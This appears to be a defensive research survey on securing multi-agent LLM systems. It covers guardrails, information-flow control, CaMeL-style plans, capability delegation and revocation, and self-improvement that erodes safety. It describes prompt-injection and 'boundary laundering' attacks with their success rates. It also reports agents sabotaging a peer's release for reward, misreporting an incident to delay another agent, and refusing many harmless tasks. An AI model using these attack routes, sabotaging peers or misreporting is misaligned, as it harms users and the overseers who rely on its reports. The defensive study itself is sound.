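Fixed rules in code do badly when the harm depends on meaning. On a set of mainly semantic attacks, *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 48.1% accuracy for fixed rules and 83.6% to 85.2% for four model judges. The combination of rules and a judge did best on a separate set of 630 actions, where the rules were already strong. Adding a judge that intervened only when confident cut missed attacks from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%.

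At the other extreme, every harmful act is a distinct operation that a rule can prohibit. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town where Grok-based agents could steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. Each crime required its own tool call. Strict rules refused 341 attempts across 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. The rules did not cover the meaning of permitted messages, so a misleading message would have passed. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol being tested, although the team registered its plans in advance and published the data.

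Their last experiment tested what happens when the central host that applies the rules cannot be trusted. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the host. When that organisation cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents. When each organisation verified a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes in 10 runs. MAS-Guard also requires a trusted program, which routes the messages. That is reasonable if one company owns the whole system, but harder to justify if agents from competing companies negotiate with each other.

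### Attaching rules to actions instead

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, attach rules to actions and other events rather than to roles or routes. Each rule names a trigger, one or more conditions, and a response. For the email system, a developer could write:

- Trigger: an agent is about to send an email.
- Check: the address does not appear in the user's request.
- Enforce: ask the user to approve.

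AgentSpec responds only if every condition is true. It can stop the task, ask the user, or have the agent's model reconsider. These responses roughly match MAS-Guard's block, confirm and reflect. AgentSpec can also carry out a preset action, such as making a self-driving car leave more space behind the vehicle in front.

In a test with a simulated household robot, hand-written AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds. Wang and colleagues based the rules on the hazards described in the same test collection, so the perfect score shows that AgentSpec can express known hazards but is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

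This design has an advantage in a changing group because a rule enforced by the program that runs the email tool also covers agents added later, as OpenAI's tool guardrails do. A charter covers only agents that the control plane can link to a role.

But AgentSpec's tests involved only single agents, and its conditions rely on the user's request and the steps taken so far. A notification agent may never have received the original request, and then the rule has no approved address to check against. The orchestrator would have to pass that address along, and the developer would have to prevent injected instructions from altering it on the way.

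### When a new role appears

None of the six benchmarks used to test MAS-Guard adds an agent or changes an agent's role during a run. ACIArena fixes the agents in each system and the order in which they act. OmniLeak's workflow has a fixed set of participants, and for AgentLeak the researchers registered every agent and route before each case began. TAMAS comes closest to an adaptive system. In one configuration, the current agent chooses which agent acts next, but the same four agents keep the same roles. We can therefore only infer from MAS-Guard's design how it would treat a new role.

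If the orchestrator creates the translation agent halfway through the task, the new agent has no charter, and its route to the notification agent is on neither list. Two settings that the developer chose beforehand determine how MAS-Guard responds. For an unknown agent, it can isolate the agent or let its messages pass. For an unlisted route, it can block the route, request reflection, or let the message through.

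The strict settings block the Portuguese summary, while the permissive ones deliver it without the charter checks, which need a registered charter for both sender and receiver. Kachuee and colleagues generally chose the strict settings, but for ACIArena they let unknown agents and unlisted routes pass because the software frameworks could produce agent names and routes that the researchers had not anticipated.

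As a compromise, a developer could review a shared charter for translators in advance, and the control plane could assign it to any translator the orchestrator creates. The TAMAS benchmark tests used a related safeguard, in which an agent kept the charter for its original role even when an attack rewrote its description. An attacker who changed the agent's instructions could not also change its rules. That protection would disappear if the orchestrator wrote both the new agent's prompt and its charter, since a single injected instruction could affect both.

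Having a separate model write the charter on the spot would avoid this problem, but the charter could still be wrong. In the MAS-Guard experiments, the coding assistant finished its work before testing began, and Kachuee and colleagues say that developers must review such charters before real use. In the AgentSpec experiments, rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87% of risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the sensitive files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent dangerous spills that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Newer models may write better rules, but a charter for a translator could fail in the same ways, by missing a private field or forbidding figures the email is supposed to contain.

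The new agent might also be an outside translation service. Kachuee and colleagues call such an agent opaque, because the guardrail has no access to its internal steps. MAS-Guard can check the summary before it reaches the service and the translation when it comes back. It cannot detect whether the service kept a copy of the figures or sent them elsewhere, and blocking the translation would not undo either.

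## Can the permitted steps be fixed before agents read untrusted data?

Kachuee and colleagues designed MAS-Guard to judge each event as it occurs, so its semantic checks must interpret text that an attacker may have written. A system can avoid part of this problem by fixing a task's permitted steps before any agent reads a web page, an email or a database row. An instruction hidden in that data then cannot add a step.

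The approach draws on two older ideas from computer security. One is control-flow integrity, which means that a program can follow only paths that a policy permits in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents. It defines a control-flow plan as a program, written beforehand, that determines which tools run and in what order. The plan may branch depending on what the tools return. A system has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan derived only from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

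Information-flow control restricts how data moves through those steps. Software labels each piece of data, for instance with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source, and uses the labels to limit where the data may go. A system needs to control both the steps and the data, because an agent can follow the permitted steps and still send an email to the wrong address.

### A graph of allowed calls

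ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues presented in 2026, applies control-flow integrity to groups of agents. According to Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, it works in two stages. In the planning stage, a language model uses trusted information to generate a graph of permitted calls, with a plain-language rule for each arrow. For the email example, the result might be:

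| Permitted call | Rule for this arrow |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator → database agent | Ask only for department statistics |
| Database agent → query tool | Read only the statistics tables |
| Orchestrator → notification agent | Pass on only the summary and the address the user gave |
| Notification agent → email tool | Send one email, to that address |

The second stage runs during the task. Ordinary code first checks whether the graph contains the proposed call. If it does, a judge model checks whether the call's content and context obey the arrow's rule. As in MAS-Guard, code can block a forbidden route, but only a model can catch a private detail in a permitted message, such as the department head's sick leave.

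Villa and colleagues consider the planning stage the main weakness. Trusted inputs protect the planning model from injected instructions, but the model may still write a rule that is too loose, which then applies for the whole task. If the third rule above said only "pass on relevant information", the judge would have little reason to stop the sick leave from being mentioned. They base this criticism on an analysis of the design and did not test it in an experiment.

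### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, which did better than MAS-Guard on the multi-agent benchmarks described earlier, relies on labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. Text that draws on two sources may go only to people who may read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

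Suppose the user and the personnel office may read both individual salaries and department averages, while the colleague may read only the averages. A summary that draws on both kinds of data may go only to the user and the personnel office, so FIDES would refuse to email it to the colleague.

A second label records integrity, and anything that depends on untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a policy can require that no untrusted data influenced the decision. A policy can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. For example, it might require that the decision to send an email and the recipient's address be trusted, but allow text from the web in the body.

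Simple labelling soon stops an agent from acting, because a model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can still have the program email the variable's contents, because that choice does not depend on them. If the task requires reading the data, FIDES passes the variable to an isolated model that has no tools and stores the answer in another variable.

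For some tasks, the planning model needs information from the untrusted data. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking recent emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, creating a calendar entry. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and pass only that answer to the planning model. The answer is too short to contain an instruction, but an attacker could still cause a false yes, so the developer has to decide whether an untrusted answer may trigger the action.

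Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with single agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but FIDES completed more harmless tasks. Averaged equally over the four areas, it completed 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under similar policies and 84% for the ordinary agent without policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead under policy checks grew from 8 points to 16.

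The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A developer facing unknown attacks cannot do this. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, got much worse results when they ran FIDES on AgentDojo to compare it with their own system. The attack success rate with FIDES was 19.4% on DeepSeek-Chat and 50.0% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44.4% on GPT-4o-mini without protection. Different labels, policies or scoring could explain the gap, so not every installation of FIDES will reach the zero in the original test.

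The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. If an agent emails the personnel office whenever a salary exceeds a limit, anyone who can see that an email went out learns something about the salary. When several agents work together, labels must stay attached to the data in every message they exchange. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states, which can reveal an unsafe flow that no single agent could see.

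### A plan written as a program

FIDES lets its planning model choose one step at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, commits to the whole plan at the start. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text. If a single agent did the whole email task, its program might look like this:

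```
rows = query_database("department averages")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these figures", rows)
send_email(to=address_from_user, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and the planning model never reads the rows or the summary. An instruction hidden in a row could make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, but it could not make the agent send private records to an outsider, because no line of the program does that.

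The program would offer less protection if it looked up the colleague's address in the database, where an attacker might have changed it. CaMeL uses information-flow control for such cases. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy written in code receives the call, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call.

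### Why secure agents can form an insecure group

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent does not make the group secure. In a database-and-messaging system much like the email example, data that one agent treated as untrusted reached another as a trusted instruction and changed the second agent's plan. They call this failure boundary laundering.

They also proved a general version for tree-shaped systems, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to run any of its tools and use the result in a later call. Any agent that reads untrusted data has another agent below or above it. If there is an agent below, some user request leads the reading agent to include the data in an instruction to it. If there is an agent above, that agent receives the data and may include it in its next instruction. Either way, an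 agent's plan comes to depend on untrusted data. Protecting each agent separately still helps against attacks that have to take over one particular agent. It stopped the attack in all five trials of the researchers' version of the OmniLeak workflow.

Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits every call to another agent into two channels. One carries a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads as its instruction. The other carries variables, which that agent's program can use but its planning model cannot read. The interpreter enforces two rules:

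1. The message may not depend on the output of any tool.
2. Each variable keeps its record of sources and readers when it moves to another agent.

In the email example, the orchestrator would send an instruction to email the attached summary to the address the user gave, and would pass the summary as a variable. The first rule gives the group control-flow integrity. Replacing each call to another agent in the orchestrator's program with that agent's own program produces a single large plan that depends only on trusted information. The second rule lets a developer enforce one data policy across the whole group.

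Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a dependency that arises only through a branch, and Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. The security argument therefore depends on stricter tracking than the current code always provides.

### What the protection costs

To test Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. The agents and their connections stayed fixed during each run. The researchers switched off all data policies, so the results measure only control-flow integrity. Each attack figure below is based on 949 runs, and utility is based on 97 harmless tasks.

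| Model | Attack success: unprotected | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Utility: unprotected | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
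| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models most vulnerable to attack without it, lost about two thirds of their utility. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points of utility on a benchmark whose attacks it already resisted, although stronger attacks might have succeeded. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks. On the other 45, Multi-CaMeL lowered its utility from 91.1% to 84.4%.

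Multi-CaMeL prevented about nine more successful attacks in 4,745 runs than using CaMeL separately in each agent, but it lowered utility by nearly 9 points on average. That tradeoff would not be worthwhile if attackers used only AgentDojo's standard attacks, which seldom crossed harmfully from one agent to another. But an attacker who knew about boundary laundering could deliberately exploit it, and separate CaMeL agents do not guarantee protection against that.

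The extra drop in score was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, where Multi-CaMeL averaged 3.2 points below running CaMeL separately in each agent. The total drop compared with no protection still varied widely between strong models. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5%, and Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%.

Most of the failures on harmless tasks happened because the plan was fixed before the agents read the data. When a result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can take it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its planning model wrote in advance. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or similar dates, and the program above it continued. Control-flow integrity does not detect this kind of fault, because every step is permitted.

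### When the task needs a translator

Suppose again that the orchestrator discovers halfway through that the recipient reads only Portuguese. The graph for the email example has no arrow to a translation agent or from one to the notification agent. The system could refuse the new agent, make a new plan, or rely on a wider graph that someone approved beforehand.

Refusal preserves the guarantee, but the recipient gets only an English summary or nothing. Weng and colleagues take this approach furthest in Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS). A user signs an ordered list of steps in advance, and the system releases them one at a time. It rejects any tool call that comes out of order or has arguments outside the signed limits. On 30 office tasks with a single main agent, NCS cut successful attacks from six to none. On harmless runs, the average share of checkpoints the agent passed fell from 32.8%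 to 26.9%. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents from the design's scope, since users can't sign steps they can't foresee.

A new plan can include the translator without weakening control-flow integrity if the plan uses only trusted information. The user could confirm the recipient's language, or the system could look it up in a staff directory that outsiders cannot edit. If the language has to come from an incoming email, the system could use FIDES's method of having an isolated model choose from a fixed list, in this case of languages. An attacker might then cause a needless translation into French, but could not add a recipient.

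Replanning is riskier when a model sets the new rules based on raw tool results. Villa and colleagues raise this concern about Progent, which controls agents' access to tools and can update its policies during a task. An instruction hidden in a tool result might cause the model to relax the policy, so they recommend that a separate, isolated model evaluate each update. This risk limits how far replanning can recover the utility that CaMeL loses, because the unexpected results that require a new step are often untrusted.

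A wide graph allows the most adaptation. If the orchestrator, database agent, translation agent and notification agent may all call one another, the graph has 4 × 3 = 12 arrows, and with ten agents it would have 90. One of the 12 lets the database agent call the notification agent, which the original graph ruled out. The system would still satisfy the definition of control-flow integrity, but only because the plan permits almost everything. Protection would depend on the rules for each arrow and on the judge, and any loose rule would leave a gap until the task ended.

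A planner that anticipates translation can avoid this choice by including one conditional branch, which sends the summary to the translation agent before the notification agent if the recipient's language is not English. Under Multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator would receive the translation and pass it on as a variable. The notification agent's planning model would never read it, so a hidden instruction in Portuguese could not change that agent's plan, even if no classifier recognised the instruction. The translation could still contain a wrong figure.

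The branch helps only with changes that someone foresaw, and none of these experiments added an agent during a run. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect that it could extend to agents with several parents, but shared memory, direct messages between equals and loops remain open problems. Until someone solves them, flexibility is safest among agents that can only read and write text. The orchestrator could add a translator or proofreader with no tools, while the program fixes the email tool, the recipient's address and the number of emails at the start.

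## How can permissions stay bounded when agents delegate to new agents?

A translation agent without tools has no permissions to misuse, but some new agents need tools. Suppose the translator has to look up departments' official Portuguese names in the staff database. The orchestrator could most easily provide access by sharing its own database login, but that login also gives access to the salary tables. An instruction hidden in the text it is translating could then make the translator read the salaries.

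### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write to its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

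The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and lets its holder use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

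Agents are especially prone to this problem because language models tend to trust input from upstream agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The same work describes a variant in which an agent without a permission launches another agent that has it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three common kits for building multi-agent systems, do not narrow permissions by default when one agent delegates to another. The authorisation standard of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, does not do so either. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but they cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. In their simulation, a hijacked agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with a shared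 credential, but an average of 1.5 when its permissions were narrowed to its subtask.

Broad permissions can cause harm without an attacker. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave two agents separate software releases to prepare, with permissions that also let each cancel the other's jobs. No agents joined or left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's release in all 52 runs when the system rewarded relative performance, listed the interfering action as an option and stated its payoff. None of the three models in this experiment interfered when the action was unlisted, although they still had the tool for it. Two newer Claude models did not interfere in any of 100 runs.

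### A grant that can only shrink

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply capabilities to delegation between agents. Their monitor runs outside the language models and checks tool calls, messages, memory writes and requests to delegate. A trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into a first grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

In the main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to another agent. The table shows both grants, and the depths are illustrative.

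| Part | Meaning | Orchestrator's grant | Formatter's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, holder | The agent that may use the grant | Orchestrator | Formatter |
| p, purpose | What the grant is for | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| L, labels | Kinds of data the holder may move | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| O, operations | What the holder may do | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
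| S, sinks | Where data may go | Reply to the user, internal storage | Reply to the user |
| d, depth | How many further levels of delegation may follow | 1 | 0 |
| r, revocation | Whether someone has cancelled the grant | Active | Active |

Each capability is an unforgeable identifier tied to one grant and, for a delegated grant, to the parent capability it came from. The monitor allows an action only if it meets six conditions:

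1. The agent proposing it is the grant's holder.
2. Its purpose falls within p.
3. Its operation is in O.
4. All the labels on the data are in L.
5. Its destination is in S.
6. The capability and all its ancestors are still active.

A separate rule limits what an agent can pass on. The monitor creates a child grant, marked here with a prime, only if

p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d

where ⪯ means "falls within". This is attenuation: a child's permissions may equal its parent's or be narrower, but never wider. The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. Because depth falls at every step, no chain of delegation can continue forever.

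Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its confidential terms to an outside address. If the formatter tries to do so, the monitor blocks it because the address is not among the formatter's sinks. The formatter can still send the summary to the user.

The instruction might also lead the orchestrator to request a formatter grant that includes the outside address. The orchestrator's own grant does not contain that address, so S′ ⊆ S is false and the monitor refuses to create the child grant. The formatter therefore never receives permission to use the address.

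Finally, suppose the user cancels the task while the formatter's job is queued. The monitor revokes the orchestrator's capability and all its descendants (cascading revocation). When the formatter runs and tries to send its summary to the user, the action meets the first five conditions but fails the sixth.

Under attenuation, an orchestrator must hold every permission it might need to pass on. In the email example, an orchestrator that creates both the database agent and the notification agent needs permission to read the database and to send email. An attacker who hijacks the orchestrator could combine those permissions to leak data.

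Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this by adding forbidden combinations of actions to each grant. If R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations, delegation combines the parent's grant with the limits of the child's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

As agents delegate to new agents, permissions narrow and prohibitions accumulate. The monitor also records earlier actions in the session, so it can block an outside email after an agent has read confidential data.

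Muruaga inserted attackers' tool calls directly into AgentDojo runs, which use a single agent. The share of data thefts that succeeded fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas of work. Utility fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Broad categories of action make such losses likely. The email task itself requires reading a database and sending an email, so a useful rule would have to distinguish salaries from department averages.

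### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attack cases by combining five office workflows, three places where an agent might read a hidden instruction, and three violations: sending data to an unapproved destination, creating a child grant that was too wide, and acting after cancellation. Each case had a harmless counterpart.

With scripted actions, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. This confirms only that the code follows its rules, since every attack was designed to break one of them. When two open models chose the actions instead, Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every proposal. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models would obey an attacker, but DelegateGuard's rules do not depend on which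 model proposes the action.

A longer study tested Qwen2.5-7B in 90 runs, half of them under attack. Agents exchanged messages in one of three preset topologies and could revise a refused action once. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (0.844) without the monitor and in nine (0.20) with it. With the monitor, the agents also finished all 45 harmless tasks.

All nine leaks came from the nine attacked runs of the code-review workflow, so DelegateGuard stopped none there, though it stopped every leak in the other four workflows. The reviewing agent had access to details of an undisclosed security flaw and had to post a comment where outsiders could read it. Its grant allowed it to post the comment regardless of what the comment contained.

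In a scripted version of the workflows, a simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, matched DelegateGuard's leak rate of 0.20. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where it refused every action and the fixed list allowed them all. In five of these, a worker acted after cancellation, and in the other five it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

### A leak that permission checks cannot stop

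Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leak reflects a limit of the whole approach. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but ignores the data's content and volume. If outsiders can see a permitted sink, the monitor will let a secret through it in at least one possible run.

The proof compares a harmless review comment with one that contains the secret. Both have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain, so the monitor has no information that distinguishes them. Since it permits the harmless comment, it must also permit the one that contains the secret.

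Whether an attack leaks data depends on the destination's visibility. In three further workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data despite DelegateGuard. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, none did. A developer could therefore hold comments in a private queue until a person releases them, or check their content semantically, as MAS-Guard does. A crude check that blocked any output containing a planted secret stopped every leak, but it also refused four of the five harmless tasks because they had to pass the same data to someone entitled to it.

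Agents can also cause harm within their permissions without leaking anything. In a second simulation, Kanchi had two agents handle security incidents and added a monitor that confined each to its assigned incident. The monitor blocked every action on the other agent's incident and cut avoidable missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. However, an agent could still delay the other by misreporting its own incident, which it had permission to edit. Pandey (2026) proves a related limit in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A monitor that judges each action separately and never raises a false alarm cannot detect a violation that appears only in a comparison of two runs.

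### Signed chains and a proof of non-amplification

DelegateGuard stores its capabilities in a table that the monitor controls. AGENTCAP, from November 2026, instead gives agents signed tokens that carry their own terms. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe it, a token permits one agent to perform one action on one resource during one session, for a declared purpose. It also has an expiry time and a budget, which limits the number of calls. For a child token, the rule is

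action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry and depth′ < depth

The delegating agent signs each new link in the chain. Before a tool runs, a gateway works back from the child's token to the original. At every link, it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the original was signed by the policy engine, the trusted program that issues original tokens. An agent that altered its budget would invalidate the signature. Verifying a chain of three delegations takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

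Like FIDES, AGENTCAP can require a trusted source for important details, such as a payment's recipient. AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero, but utility on harmless tasks fell by 7.2 points.

Those figures come from one run per setting and do not cover delegation. In separate multi-agent scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in another session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not tested attackers who adapt to the system, or delegation between organisations.

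The non-amplification theorem, also from November 2026, states the general principle behind such chains. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, define a grant by the effects it allows, such as "disclose the summary to Alice", because a permission to send email does not specify which email. A child grant may allow only effects that its parent allows, and it must keep the parent's obligations, constraints and time limits. If Cᵢ is the set of effects allowed after *i* delegations, then

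Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

Each delegation produces a grant no wider than the one before, so by induction every grant stays within the first one, C₀. An enforcement point checks every action against the grant presented, so no action can have an effect outside C₀. The theorem holds however many agents join and whatever text leads them to act.

An attacker may still influence choices that the grant leaves open. If the grant allows disclosure to either Alice or Bob, a hidden instruction could switch the recipient. Wei and Xiong present a formal model but have not measured a working system.

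Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates an agent's authority as the intersection of all the permission sets along its delegation chain. An overly wide grant in the middle of the chain therefore can't give the agent a permission that any other grant in the chain lacks.

### When agents share budgets or parents

Even if each new agent is limited to its parent's permissions, the new agents together can exceed them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200. The successors must instead divide whatever remains of the original budget. Restoring an old version of an agent must not restore budget it has already spent.

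Wei and Xiong let agents share a limit through a common ledger. Before an agent spends anything, the ledger checks and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, and so maintains

reserved + spent ≤ B

where B is the total budget. In the email example, the limit might be one email. Two notification agents could both have permission to send it, but only the one that reserved it first could do so.

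Cancellation becomes harder when an agent has several parents. Suppose a reporting orchestrator and a payroll orchestrator both delegate to the same translation agent. If the reporting orchestrator withdraws its delegation, a rule that revokes the translator and everything below it will also interrupt the payroll work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, instead revoke only the agents that have lost every valid chain of delegation:

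revoked agents = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here G is the graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain in G connects to an original grant. The backslash removes the second set from the first. If both orchestrators withdraw at once, the system has to remove both delegations before calculating. Handling them separately would revoke no agents, because the other delegation would still be in place during each calculation.

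Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, and in 13 of them at least one agent had more than one parent. DelegateGuard's tree connects capabilities rather than agents, so a translator shared by several orchestrators could hold a separate capability from each and lose one while keeping the rest.

### Cancelling work that has already left

A revoked agent may already have handed a job to another service. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a queued message that completes a reservation after the controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the original token and seen the local program exit. They propose a fence at every place where an action can take effect, which rejects any new action that depends on the cancelled authority.

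The protocol's tests used scripted scenarios and no language models. The late action went through in three runs without a fence, but the fence rejected it in four runs that had one, including a restart and an old process that was still running. DelegateGuard's check works like a fence for actions that pass through its monitor, but it cannot stop a job that an outside service has already accepted.

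Common software has weaker controls. *Airlock* (2026) notes that the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, attempts cancellation without guaranteeing it, and that CrewAI has no command to stop or cancel a run. According to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), whether a cancelled tool call still takes effect can depend on the programming language it runs in. Even a perfect fence cannot recall data an agent has already delivered.

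### The first grant and the routes around it

All three systems assume that someone issues the first grant correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by changing the adapter's output and leaving the monitor unchanged. With the narrowest suitable grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added a single outside destination "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the 15 that failed all relied on a cancelled task. A grant without permission to transmit blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

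AGENTCAP similarly relies on a trusted policy, signing keys and gateway. Some attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o exploited details the policy left unrestricted or sources it had not marked as untrusted. Wei and Xiong's theorem assumes that the service issuing grants is honest. Their wider guarantee, that no effect falls outside the grant, also requires an accurate description of everything each tool can do. A translation tool that secretly kept a copy of the text would violate that assumption without breaking any delegation rule.

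In an adaptive system, the first grant determines how much can change without human approval. The orchestrator can add a translator that uses existing data and destinations. But no agent in the chain can authorise the use of an outside translation service that the first grant does not cover. DelegateGuard's design requires the user or an organisational rule to confirm the new destination.

The systems also assume that every relevant action is checked. For DelegateGuard, this includes messages and memory writes, and the developer must prevent agents from opening their own network connections. AGENTCAP checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack whose goal is a misleading reply. Many existing tools would let agents bypass these checks. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. An agent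 that can reach such a server directly can use its tools even if its grant doesn't allow it.

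## How can a system change its structure without weakening its safeguards?

A system can become less safe without any agent gaining a permission. An orchestrator might remove the agent that reviews outgoing emails, or rearrange the group so that a reckless answer overrides a careful one. Both changes satisfy the attenuation rules described above, which only limit what a new agent may do. Self-improving systems make many such changes, usually choosing them by task score.

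### How improvement can erode safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for self-improvement that causes unintended harm. In one experiment, they ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, on coding problems. It started from a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three independent attempts at each problem, then chose among them. The researchers then gave both workflows requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

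No step in the new workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed answer, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation. A rough calculation shows how much the arrangement alone could do. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the choosing step took any answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

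0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are not really independent. The model itself had not changed. Prompting the choosing step to consider safety lowered the attack success rate only to 77.5%.

In another experiment, agents running on eight models could write a tool during a harmless task and reuse it in a similar task where security mattered. Across 25 pairs of tasks, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. The tool had a security hole in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool unsafely. Scanning every new tool would therefore miss nearly half of the failures. The experiment does not show how much reuse contributed to the failures, since models also write insecure code for one-off jobs.

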